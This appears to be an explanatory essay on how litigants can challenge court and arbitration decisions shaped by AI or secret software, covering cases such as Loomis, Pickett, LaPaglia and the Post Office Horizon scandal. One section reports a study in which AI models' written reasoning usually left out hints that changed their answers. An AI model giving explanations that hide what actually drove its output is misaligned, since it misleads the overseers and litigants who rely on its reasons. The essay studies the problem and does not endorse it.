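A civil judgment from the court in Oristano, Sardinia, left no doubt that the judge had used AI. It contained a chatbot's reply to the judge, which began "Perfetto" and offered to write a paragraph of reasoning in the style of a judgment. Lawyers for the losing company saw the passage and appealed.

The Court of Appeal in Cagliari rejected the challenge in July 2026, though the decision drew wide attention only in October. L'Unione Sarda's *L'AI indossa la toga* reports that, in the three-judge panel's view, the origin of a sentence does not show that the judge let a machine interpret the law or weigh the evidence. Italian law reserves those tasks to the judge, but the company had to prove that the judge had given them up.

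The chatbot's reply partly supports the judge. It offered a paragraph consistent with the approach the judge wanted to take, which suggests the judge had already chosen one. But it does not show whether the judge had decided who should win before asking for help. La Verità's *Giudice usa l'Intelligenza artificiale, il collega lo grazia* quotes commentators on the legal site Salvis Juribus, who distinguish between asking software to present a conclusion clearly and asking it who is right.

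Dire's *Giustizia, 'assolto' l'uso dell'IA in una sentenza* reported that Italy's national lawyers' association called the decision flagrantly contradictory, because Italian courts have penalised lawyers for careless use of AI. The comparison isn't exact, because courts have punished lawyers for citing invented judgments, and nobody has reported an invented citation in the Oristano ruling.

Francesco Petrelli, who heads the association of Italian criminal lawyers, raised a broader objection, telling Libero Quotidiano that opaque algorithms conflict with a judge's duty to give rational reasons (*Giudice scagionato, "chi gli ha scritto la sentenza*). TVN24's *Skorzystał ze sztucznej inteligencji. Teraz sprawa trafiła do Sądu Najwyższego* reports that the company has since taken its case to Italy's highest court, where it plans to argue that pasting the exchange into the judgment was itself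 a serious error.

Colombia's Constitutional Court reached a similar result in ruling T-323 of 2024, though it had better evidence of how the judge had used the tool. In January 2023 a judge in Cartagena upheld an order requiring a health insurer to waive fees for an autistic child's treatment. He asked ChatGPT questions about the case and copied the answers into his judgment. The Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because he had given his own legal reasons and had consulted the chatbot only after reaching his decision. It still warned that AI must not replace a judge's reasoning, and told the judiciary's governing body to issue guidelines.

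Colombia's Constitutional Court could examine the use of ChatGPT in the ruling without anyone complaining about it. Judges must send the court every ruling in a *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights, and the court selects some for review. The child's family had won, so they had no reason to challenge the ruling.

In Malaysia, the dispute was about whether courts could use AI at all. In 2020, courts in the states of Sabah and Sarawak began testing software that recommended sentences for drug possession and rape. Hamid Ismail, a defence lawyer, objected when a magistrate used it in sentencing his client for drug possession. He argued that the Criminal Procedure Code did not provide for such a tool and that its use was unconstitutional.

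Magistrates could depart from the software's recommendation, and reportedly followed it in only about a third of cases. That makes it hard to argue that the software had taken over sentencing in general, but it may still have determined the sentence where a magistrate did follow it. American appeals over risk scores face the same difficulty. Malaysia's highest court does not appear to have ruled on Hamid's constitutional argument.

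### Why undue reliance is harder to prove than a fake citation

An opponent can show that a cited case does not exist by searching a legal database, without knowing how the citation got into the ruling. Undue reliance on AI is harder to prove because it concerns how the judge reached the decision. Webber Wentzel explains that South African law presumes that judges keep their oath unless a litigant produces cogent evidence to the contrary. The best evidence would come from the judge's drafts, which are confidential.

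The cases mostly fit this pattern. Opponents found the mistakes in *Shahid*, in *FJL*, and in the opinions of Neals and Wingate. In the five American cases, the courts withdrew or vacated all or part of the ruling. The challenge in Cagliari failed even though the judgment contained part of the judge's conversation with the chatbot. In Colombia, the judge's openness probably helped save his ruling, because the Constitutional Court could see what he had asked and how he had used the answers. Hamid knew that the magistrate had used software, but had no way to show how much it had affected the sentence.

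*FJL* shows that proof that an authority is fake may not establish who made the decision. Even with a confirmed list of errors, Opperman could not say that the acting judge had used AI, let alone that AI had decided the case.

Some invented material is also harder to find than a fake case name. Neals cited real cases but misstated what they had decided, so someone had to read the cases to notice the errors. In *Payne*, the false citations remained after the prosecutor's work and the trial court's edits, and the justices raised them only after the appeal had reached the state's highest court. Citations are easy to check only for someone with the time and access.

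Appeals therefore catch careless use of AI more reliably than heavy use. If a judge let a chatbot choose the winner, then checked every citation and deleted the chatbot's greeting from the ruling, the losing party would have almost nothing to challenge except the result.

### Should appeal courts stop deferring?

One response is for appeal courts to review AI-assisted decisions more closely. Judge Schlegel, who sits on an appeal court in Louisiana, argues in *Rethinking Appellate Review in the Age of AI-Assisted Judicial Decisions* for de novo review of all aspects of such decisions. This would include findings of fact and rulings on evidence, on which American appeal courts usually defer to the trial judge.

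Appeal courts defer to trial judges on facts largely because the judge saw the witnesses and can explain why one seemed more truthful than another. Schlegel argues that this reason weakens when software has analysed the evidence or recommended the damages, and asks why a court would ever "give deference to a bot". An appeal court can't ask the software how it weighed the evidence, and it usually can't inspect the training data for bias.

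Suppose a trial judge awards $400,000 for an injury after software suggests that figure. Under ordinary review, the appeal court might uphold the award because it falls within a reasonable range, even if the appeal judges would have chosen $250,000. Under de novo review, they would set the amount themselves, so an unexplained bias in the software would matter less.

Schlegel concedes that this would probably give appeal courts more work and slow down cases. Judges would have to read far more of the trial record, and a transcript does not show how a witness behaved. If the outcome depended on whether a witness was lying, the appeal judges might do worse than a trial judge who had used AI but also heard the testimony. They could order a new hearing, but then the parties would have to pay for much of the trial again.

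De novo review would also have made little difference in the fake citation cases. Whether a precedent exists and what it means are questions of law, which American appeal courts already decide afresh. The change would help litigants most when AI had influenced a finding of fact, but they often would not know that it had.

A court would also need a rule about how much AI use justifies closer review. If any use were enough, an appeal court could stop deferring to a judge's findings on witness credibility because the judge had asked a chatbot to summarise a contract, even though the chatbot had never assessed the witnesses. Judges might then hide their use of AI. If the rule required undue reliance, litigants would again have to prove how the judge had used AI in private.

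It seems more workable to adopt a narrower rule under which appeal courts withdraw deference only from findings that AI influenced, and judges disclose which findings those were. *Shahid* offers a model for errors visible in the ruling itself. The appeal court stopped presuming the order was sound, but it sent the facts back to a trial judge instead of deciding them from an incomplete record.

### Arbitration and the AI arbitrator

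In arbitration, the parties agree to have a private decision-maker, the arbitrator, settle their dispute. The decision, called an award, is binding, and a court can set it aside only on narrow grounds. Under the US Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, the main grounds are fraud or corruption, evident bias, misconduct such as refusing to hear important evidence, and exceeding the powers that the parties gave the arbitrator. An ordinary mistake of law or fact is not enough, and the Supreme Court held in *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008) that parties cannot add to the Act's grounds by contract.

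A fake precedent that would get a Georgia court order overturned might still leave an arbitral award in place. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that he doubted a hallucinated citation alone would be enough to overturn an award (*Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, 2026).

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has built an AI arbitration process with these limits. Its AI arbitrator handles low-value construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone, and both sides must agree to use it. The parties submit their claims and evidence, and can check the system's summary of their arguments. The software then assesses the evidence and the merits and drafts a recommended award with legal reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft for accuracy and issues the final award.

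The AAA says the process takes 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, and it expects to extend the tool to more complex areas such as consumer and employment disputes. Its guidance tells arbitrators to use independent judgment, verify AI output and disclose the tools they use. These safeguards would make it hard for the losing party to complain that AI produced the draft, since both parties had agreed to its use. The losing party could still argue that the arbitrator signed the draft without reviewing it, but would need evidence.

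*LaPaglia v. Valve* raised the question of what happens when an arbitrator uses AI without the parties' agreement. John LaPaglia, a consumer, lost an AAA arbitration against Valve, which runs the video game marketplace Steam. In April 2025 he asked a federal court in California to vacate the award. He claimed that the arbitrator had exceeded his powers by combining LaPaglia's claims with other people's without consent, and had handed his role to AI.

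The evidence that the arbitrator had used AI was mixed. According to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, the award came 15 days after the last brief, over the Christmas and New Year holidays, and the arbitrator had allegedly mentioned having used ChatGPT in the past and wanting to finish before a trip. The award also described horror elements in the video game platform Roblox. LaPaglia said this description was false and the subject had never come up in the case. A law clerk had asked ChatGPT about the passage, and it replied that AI had probably written it.

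ChatGPT's opinion is almost worthless as evidence, because chatbots cannot reliably identify AI-written text. The Roblox passage is stronger evidence of unfairness. An arbitrator who relies on facts that neither side raised denies both sides the chance to respond, whether the facts came from a chatbot or a newspaper.

Valve replied that LaPaglia offered only the ChatGPT exchange as evidence. It added that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned his lawyer for submitting AI-fabricated citations, and that the petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that did not contain it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) sets out both sides' arguments.

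The court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction on 9 December 2025, without considering whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether that would matter. LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) explains that the Federal Arbitration Act does not by itself give federal courts jurisdiction, and that the case did not meet the $75,000 threshold for disputes between citizens of different states. In June 2026, Law360's case page, *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation*, still listed the dismissal as the latest development. A state court could hear a similar challenge, though the deadlines for contesting awards are short.

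The Quebec Superior Court did reach the issue four months later, in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). It annulled an arbitral award that had dismissed a clinic's C$1,225,000 claim for missing a contractual deadline. Every legal source in the award was fake, including three court decisions, an arbitral award and an article under a real professor's name. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes this as the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning.

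The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, later said that he wrote the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities, which he did not check. If so, AI did not determine who won. But the fake sources were the only legal authorities behind his reasoning, and the court concluded on the balance of probabilities that he had improperly delegated his role. The court did not require expert evidence that he had used AI.

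This is the clearest exception to the pattern in the court cases, because the fake citations themselves proved undue reliance on AI. The court did not treat the award's legal errors as a separate reason to annul it, and it allowed that awards could be upheld where the use of AI was minor. Sookman (2026) traces the decision to the principle that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to have that person decide. Courts may find it easier to apply that principle to a private arbitrator than to question a fellow judge.

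Results would differ under other countries' laws. In England, a party challenging an award must show a serious irregularity that caused substantial injustice, so a fake citation that did not affect the outcome might not be enough. A party can also lose the right to object by missing something that reasonable diligence would have revealed. Mayer Brown warns that this could force lawyers to check their opponents' citations during the arbitration, though they could hardly catch a fake citation that first appears in the award. In France, only a natural person can serve as an arbitrator, so an award would be open to challenge if AI had actually decided the case.

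Some companies nevertheless want to remove the human from arbitration. In *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) promote Arbitrus.ai, a fully automated service with a flat fee of $10,000. They report no hallucinations and two ungrounded sources in a test on 100 hypothetical disputes. But they were testing their own product, and hypothetical disputes may not reproduce the odd facts and gaps in documentation found in real ones.

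California's Senate approved a bill in January 2026 to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, and sent it to the state Assembly. Horton told Bloomberg Government that federal arbitration law might override a complete state ban on AI in arbitration. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, questions whether American courts would enforce an award that no human had approved. If courts did enforce one, a party who had agreed to let software decide would have little basis for objecting that the arbitrator had delegated the decision, and would have no right to have a court correct an ordinary mistake.

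## Can the losing party find out what the software did?

The losing party can usually find out only part of what the software did. To challenge the software's role in a decision, a person has to learn that the court used it, see the information that went into it, find out how it produced its output, and show that the output changed the decision. Defendants can often see the information behind a risk score but rarely learn the formula. Many judges do not have to disclose that they used generative AI.

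### Learning that a judge used AI

A risk score normally appears in a report that the defence receives before sentencing. A judge's use of generative AI leaves no such record, so a litigant depends on the judge to mention it.

Rule 10.430 in the Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) covers the use of generative AI by court staff for any purpose and by judges for tasks other than deciding cases. Courts that allow generative AI had to adopt a policy by 15 December 2025. The policy must require any work for the public that "consists entirely" of AI output to carry a label that identifies the system and describes how the court used it.

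A separate provision, standard 10.80, covers judges who use AI to decide cases. It advises them to take reasonable steps to verify AI material and to "consider whether to disclose" AI use in content for the public, so a judge who considers disclosure and decides against it has still followed the standard.

An earlier, stricter proposal for rule 10.430 from California Courts would have required disclosure when AI output made up "a substantial portion" of the final work. A court employee who used AI to write 19 paragraphs of a public notice and wrote the twentieth herself would have had to disclose this under the proposal, but does not have to under the final rule.

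The Los Angeles and Riverside courts also require disclosure only when AI wrote the whole document, according to CalMatters. Los Angeles judges must edit the pilot software's drafts, so their rulings would almost never require disclosure. Neither court would say whether the parties know about the testing.

The main argument for mandatory disclosure is that people cannot challenge something they do not know about. With disclosure, the parties would also know to check a ruling's citations while they still have time to appeal. Disclosure can protect a judge too, as it probably did in the Colombian ChatGPT case.

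Opponents can reply that judges do not disclose which clerk wrote a first draft, and that a label would lead to appeals from people who have no other complaint. AI use is also hard to define. About a dozen of the 51 California courts that answered CalMatters' records requests said they use AI tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft. If every ruling in those courts carried a label because someone had run an AI-assisted search, litigants would soon ignore the labels. Brad Hill, who chaired the task force behind California's rule, said the rule struck "the best balance between uniformity and flexibility", as quoted in Canadian Lawyer's *California Judicial Council implements rule for generative artificial intelligence use in court*.

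These objections are good reasons not to require a label for every use of AI, but they are much weaker against a duty to disclose that AI summarised the evidence, proposed an outcome or wrote the reasons. Courts could also keep the prompts and outputs under seal, so that a higher court could examine them if someone challenged the ruling.

### Glenn Rodriguez and the wrong answer on his form

In 2016 New York's parole board refused to release Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation but a high COMPAS score. He checked his assessment form and found that an official had wrongly answered a question about his conduct in prison. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, who publicised the case in 2017, explained that he still could not show how much the mistake had raised his score, because the company that made COMPAS kept the weights secret. The board granted him parole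 in 2017.

Input errors are the easiest kind for the affected person to find because they concern that person's own life. Rodriguez knew from experience how he had behaved in prison. A defendant can check a list of arrests against memory and court records, but cannot tell from memory whether the formula gives arrests too much weight.

Some inputs are harder to dispute because they record an official's opinion. A prisoner can more easily prove that he received no disciplinary reports in ten years than that an interviewer misjudged his attitude.

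Litigants do not normally see the documents and instructions given to a drafting tool. If a clerk forgets to upload a tenant's photographs of a leaking roof, the tenant may notice only that the ruling does not mention them. She could reasonably appeal on the ground that the judge ignored evidence, without learning that the photographs were not uploaded.

### *State v. Loomis*

The leading American case on secret risk scores is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent.

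The report prepared for Loomis's sentencing included COMPAS scores, which rated him a high risk on all three scales: pretrial, general and violent reoffending. It also warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender went to prison or how severe the sentence was. The judge cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history when he ruled out probation. Loomis received a total of six years in prison and five years of supervision.

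Loomis argued that the use of his COMPAS scores at sentencing violated due process. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret, so he could not test whether his scores were accurate. He also objected that the scores rested on group data and took gender into account. His expert testified that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

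The Supreme Court upheld the sentence without a dissent. It reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge and could argue that the scores were wrong. He could also check the report's 21 questions and answers, which listed 12 previous arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole.

A defendant who can check the inputs can challenge wrong data, but will struggle to challenge the method. If COMPAS gave too much weight to arrests, Loomis would not discover it by confirming that he had been arrested 12 times. The secrecy also made it hard to argue about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed that it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men. The court could not establish which was true, but decided that using gender made the scores more accurate.

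The court did limit how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it cannot be the determining factor in whether a person can safely live in the community under supervision. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must include these limits and warn the judge that:

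- the company has kept secret how it weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating;
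- the tool was meant for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not sentencing.

The warnings could make judges more cautious, but they include no instructions for adjusting a particular score. For example, a judge warned that an 8 out of 10 may be biased still does not know whether it should be a 6.

Two justices wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, though an outsider would struggle to check which a judge had done. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She noted that the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers, yet had refused a brief from Northpointe.

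### Later cases and the Houston teachers

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in June 2017, so there is no national ruling on secret risk scores. That year, in *State v. Walls*, a Kansas appeals court held that a judge had violated a defendant's right to due process by denying him access to the details of his risk assessment. This is consistent with *Loomis*, since Walls could not check the answers in his assessment. Neither decision gives a defendant the right to see the formula.

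A group of teachers in Houston had more success challenging EVAAS, a program their school district used to estimate from test results how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' progress. Teachers could lose their jobs over a low score. The software company SAS kept the program secret, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge in Texas refused to dismiss the teachers' due process claim before trial, reasoning that they had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. The district said that correcting even a known error in one teacher's data would mean paying to run the whole analysis again, which could change other teachers' scores. The district settled that October and agreed not to fire teachers on the basis of scores that could not be verified.

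The judge did not order SAS to reveal its code. In his view, if an agency's secret algorithm made its decisions unfair, the remedy was to overturn the agency's policy and keep the trade secret protected. This approach could also work for courts, since a court that cannot explain a score can stop using it.

The Houston teachers got more protection for their jobs than Loomis got for his liberty. The main difference between the cases is that the Houston district could base a dismissal on the score itself, whereas the judge in Loomis's case had given other reasons for the sentence.

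### Source code in *State v. Pickett*

In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey gave a defendant access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program the state had used to analyze DNA evidence against him. The case concerned a 2017 shooting in Jersey City that killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl. Police found a revolver and a ski mask along the route Pickett had taken. Laboratory staff could not interpret the DNA from the revolver by ordinary methods, so the state used TrueAllele, which linked Pickett to both items.

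TrueAllele calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the DNA results would be if the sample contained the suspect's DNA with how probable they would be if it contained an unrelated person's DNA instead. A ratio of 1,000 means the results are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed. A coding error could change the ratio without any visible sign of a mistake.

The company, Cybergenetics, offered to let a defence expert inspect the code under supervision and on video. The expert could take only handwritten notes and would face an automatic $1,000,000 fine for breaking the agreement. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of the company, estimated that reading the 170,000 lines of code at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years. The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, objected that he could not run the code or email other specialists about it.

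Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* notes that other state courts had protected TrueAllele's code as a trade secret. The New Jersey appeal court disagreed, holding that a defendant who shows a "particularized need" can have the code, bug reports, change logs and test records under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and how they may use it. Judges must consider whether there is a rational basis for the request, how specific it is, how to protect the company's property, and any other relevant facts. Lawyers who break such an order could lose their licences or face criminal contempt, according to Criminal Legal News.

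The state had relied on more than thirty validation studies and publications. Upturn, an organisation that works on technology and justice, pointed out that the version of TrueAllele used in Pickett's case was newer than every validation study cited. The appeal court also gave weight to errors that experts had found in other forensic software after courts made the code available. The makers of STRmix (2021), one of those programs, replied that some of the claims about it in the case's briefs were incorrect.

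*Pickett* may not help someone like Loomis, because it concerned a hearing on whether new software was reliable enough for its results to be used as trial evidence. Loomis had argued that COMPAS would fail such a test, but the Wisconsin court did not consider the point because Wisconsin's rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. A program that helps convict someone can therefore face closer scrutiny than one that helps decide the sentence.

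Even with access to the code, a defendant may not learn what the software did without experts who have time to review it. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (Superior Court of New Jersey, 2025), a man accused of four murders challenged DNA results from the STRmix software. His computer experts said the software needed a comprehensive review, but none of them had completed one. After twelve days of testimony and argument, the judge found STRmix reliable and admitted the results.

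### What an explanation must contain in the EU

The EU's Court of Justice considered what counts as an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, point out that the court recognised that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", mainly so that they can contest automated decisions.

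The court held that the explanation must describe, in a form the person can understand, the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula is not enough, but showing how far a change in the data would have changed the result may be. For example, the credit agency could tell a customer that she would have passed if one unpaid bill had not been on her record. If the bill belongs to someone else, she then knows what to dispute and why.

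National law cannot simply exclude trade secrets from this right. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person can see.

The GDPR right covers only fully automated decisions, so Metikoš and van Domselaar conclude that in court it would apply only to "robot judges". The AI Act's right to an explanation covers tools that assist judges, but it may not be usable yet.

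Metikoš and van Domselaar also distinguish general explanations from specific ones. A general explanation describes how a system usually works and how it performed in tests. ADELE, a pilot system for Italian and Bulgarian judges that analyses case law and can predict outcomes, gives only general explanations. A specific explanation gives the reasons for one output, as the Brazilian system INACIA does when it assesses whether a case has legal merit. A specific explanation is more useful to a litigant than a general one, as long as it is true.

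### Why an AI-written explanation may be misleading

An explanation is faithful if it shows how the system reached its result, and merely plausible if it gives reasons that could have led to that result. A large language model writes an explanation the way it writes anything else, by generating text that fits what came before, without looking up a record of its own calculations. If someone asks why it recommended ruling for the landlord, it can produce a sensible legal argument whether or not that argument affected the recommendation.

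In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether AI models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and, when a hint led a model to change its answer, checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, so these figures may not apply to the software courts use today, but they show that detailed reasoning can leave out what decided the answer.

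Human judges can also give reasons that differ from their real motives. A plausible explanation still has some value, because an appeal court can check whether the stated reasons are legally correct. But the explanation would not reveal whether the software favours the side whose brief it reads first.

A better way to find such a problem is to run the software again with one detail changed. If the recommendation reverses when only the order of the briefs changes, the order matters, regardless of the software's explanation. The tester would have to repeat this several times because a language model's answers can vary between identical runs. A litigant could do this only with access to the same version of the system and the same inputs.

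### Do courts need secret software?

Companies have a real interest in secrecy. Perlin testified that at least ten other groups had developed software similar to his, and competitors could profit from his code. If courts made every supplier publish its work, some might stop selling to them.

A protective order deals with much of this concern, since a defendant wants to test the software, not sell it. But it stops experts from sharing what they learn. Under the order that Pickett's lawyers proposed, they could use the code only to prepare his defence. An expert who found an error might be unable to warn the next defendant.

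The losing party can find out what the software did if its rules are published, and simple scoring rules are the easiest to publish. The Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts use when deciding whether to release people before trial, relies on nine facts about a person's age, current charge and record. Its scale for missed court dates runs from zero to seven points. A defendant gets one point each for a pending charge, a previous conviction and a failure to appear more than two years ago. One failure in the past two years adds two points, and more than one adds four. If the file wrongly shows that a defendant missed a hearing last year, she can see that the mistake added two points.

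Simple rules can be as accurate as complex ones. Justice Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests performed as well as COMPAS. Results like that make a secret formula for risk scores hard to justify. In 2019, Idaho passed a law that opens pretrial risk tools to public inspection and prevents their makers from using trade secrecy to block a defendant's requests for information.

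Making more complex tools open source, so that anyone can read their code, partly solves this problem. Experts can then search the code of a DNA program for mistakes and publish what they find. This works less well for a language model, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, and reading them does not reveal why its output favoured one party's argument.

### Showing that the software changed the result

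A challenger who knows the inputs and the method may still lose if the judge would have reached the same decision without the software. After Loomis asked for a new sentence, the trial judge said it "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. The Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that the judge had given the scores little or no weight. Loomis's lawyer had also conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned the scores.

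The judge may well have been right, since Loomis had a long record. But the judge made the statement after Loomis had challenged him, and people are not always aware of what influenced them. In Wisconsin, a defendant must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor, which is almost impossible if the judge denies it.

Courts could make it easier to find out how software affected a decision by asking judges to record a provisional decision before they see a score or an AI draft. If a judge wrote down probation and then chose prison after seeing a high score, an appeal court would have some evidence of the score's effect. Recording provisional decisions would take extra time, so it might be worth doing only when someone's liberty is at stake. If there is no such record and a party proves a serious error in a score that the judge cited, it would be fairer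 for a different judge to decide again without the score than to ask the first judge whether the score mattered.

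## How have errors in justice software come to light?

In six well-documented cases, errors in justice software were exposed mostly by the people they had harmed, or by those people's families, advisers and lawyers. Court staff exposed one of the six, and no routine audit exposed any, although officials reviewed several of the systems while the error was still there.

Only two of the six systems, an online divorce form and a case-management system in England and Wales, belonged to courts. The Post Office's Horizon system supplied evidence to criminal courts. Prison software in Washington State calculated how much of a judge's sentence each prisoner would serve. MiDAS in Michigan and Robodebt in Australia produced benefit debts, which people could challenge before a tribunal. None of the six used generative AI, which courts adopted too recently for a comparable record to exist.

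### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The Post Office, a state-owned company, introduced the Horizon accounting system in its British branches in 1999. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most of the branches, had to repay any shortfall that Horizon showed. Some shortfalls came from software faults when no money was missing. The Post Office used Horizon's figures to prosecute subpostmasters for theft, fraud and false accounting.

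Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. Dillon's *Government considers ending 'computer is right' rule following Horizon scandal* reports over 900, probably because it includes cases that other prosecutors brought.

A change in the law of evidence made these prosecutions easier. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone using a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing the section, and the Post Office supported the change. After the repeal took effect in 2000, courts presumed under common law that a computer had been working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

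The old rule had been a nuisance in ordinary cases because prosecutors had to prove, for example, that a breath-testing machine was working even when nobody seriously doubted it. But the barrister Paul Marshall, who acted for many subpostmasters, argues that the repeal was based on the false beliefs that users can see most computer errors and that users' own typing causes most of them. A subpostmaster saw only a shortfall on a screen, which looked the same whether the cause was theft, a typing mistake or a bug.

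To rebut the presumption, a defendant needed evidence held by the Post Office and Fujitsu, the company that supplied Horizon. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* notes that the High Court later criticised making the party without access to the system explain what was wrong with it. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, blamed Horizon at her trial in 2010 and repeatedly asked for data that could have tested it, but she did not get what she needed. The jury convicted her of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant.

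Appeals failed to expose the problem for the same reason. The Post Office knew about bugs but did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted, so those people had no new evidence to take to a higher court. Many had also pleaded guilty to false accounting in the hope of avoiding prison, which made an appeal harder.

The story came out through the press and a group lawsuit. In May 2009 the trade magazine Computer Weekly reported the experiences of seven subpostmasters, and by September some of them had formed an action group, according to the timeline in its article *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. In 2013 Second Sight, forensic accountants working for the Post Office, reported that defects had caused wrong balances in some branches. That July a barrister also warned the Post Office that a prosecution expert witness had failed to disclose bugs he knew about.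 The Post Office did not pass this warning on to the people it had convicted, and it dismissed Second Sight in 2015.

About 550 subpostmasters then sued together. The Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money fighting them. It lost in December 2019, when the High Court found that Horizon's bugs had caused false shortfalls. The claimants' evidence included Fujitsu's own records of known errors, which defendants in the criminal trials had been unable to use. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's.

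Defendants still face the same presumption. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice published a call for evidence on changing it, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, but no reform appears to have followed by October 2026. Restoring section 69 would also restore its inconvenience. A narrower rule could require a party relying on a system to hand over the system's bug reports once the other side raises a specific doubt, much as the New Jersey court allowed in *Pickett*.

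### Release dates in Washington State

Prisoners in Washington State can shorten most sentences by up to a third through good behaviour and approved programmes, but they must serve in full any time a judge adds for using a weapon. In July 2002 the state's Supreme Court held that the Department of Corrections had wrongly denied some prisoners with this added time the credit they had earned in a county jail before sentencing. The department introduced a new error when it changed its software to comply with the ruling.

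The Washington Governor's Office's *Investigative Report* (2016), written by two former federal prosecutors, explains the mistake. Suppose a prisoner with a main sentence of 1,490 days spent 138 days in jail before prison and earned 69 days of credit in jail. The department should have subtracted both numbers from his sentence, leaving 1,283 days, and allowed him to earn up to a third of that, about 428 days. With the 69 days from jail, his total credit would be about 497 days, a third of the sentence.

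The software subtracted only the 69 days of credit. It then took a third of the remaining 1,421 days, about 474, which brought the total credit to 543 days. The prisoner left 46 days early because he received credit twice for the same 138 days in jail. Northwest News Network reported that Dan Pacholke, who ran the department when the story broke, compared the error to using two shop coupons in the wrong order. On a $500 purchase, a shopper with coupons for $100 off and 20% off pays $320 if the $100 comes off first and $300 if it comes off last.

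The error would usually be described as rare, since it affected only prisoners whose sentences had an unusual feature. The Washington Governor's Office first estimated that it had affected as many as 3,200 people, about 3% of everyone released over 13 years, and that half of them had left prison at least 49 days early.

Nobody appears to have complained for the first ten years. Prisoners gained from the error and had no reason to challenge it, while victims were not parties and seldom knew how to work out the correct release date. Staff who calculated dates by hand did not find the mistake either, because they used the same wrong formula as the computer. In 2007 Ronda Larson, a lawyer in the state attorney general's office, questioned part of the method in an email but did not realise that it was causing early releases.

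In December 2012 the father of a stabbing victim asked why his child's attacker, Curtis Robinson, was due for release so soon. The department's victim services manager calculated the release date himself and agreed with the father. Robinson's correct release date was 45 days after the scheduled one.

The department then took three years to repair the software. Larson advised staff to correct Robinson's date by hand and to let the other prisoners wait for the repair. She reasoned that after ten years a few more months would make little difference, and that the matter was less urgent because no court had forced the department to act. The programmer and the tester estimated that the repair would take them 36 hours in total, but managers postponed it 16 times, usually without recording why.

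Correcting the dates by hand in the meantime would have been manageable. Between 23 and 31 prisoners on the department's list were due for release in each of the first four months of 2013. A simple calculation took five or ten minutes, though a complex one could take several hours.

An audit during this delay also left the error in place. In the summer of 2013, the department checked the jail credit in all its sentences because of a new law. Wendy Stigall, the records manager in charge, already knew about the faulty formula and had asked for the repair. But her six pages of instructions to staff did not mention the fault, so staff could follow them exactly and still approve a wrong release date.

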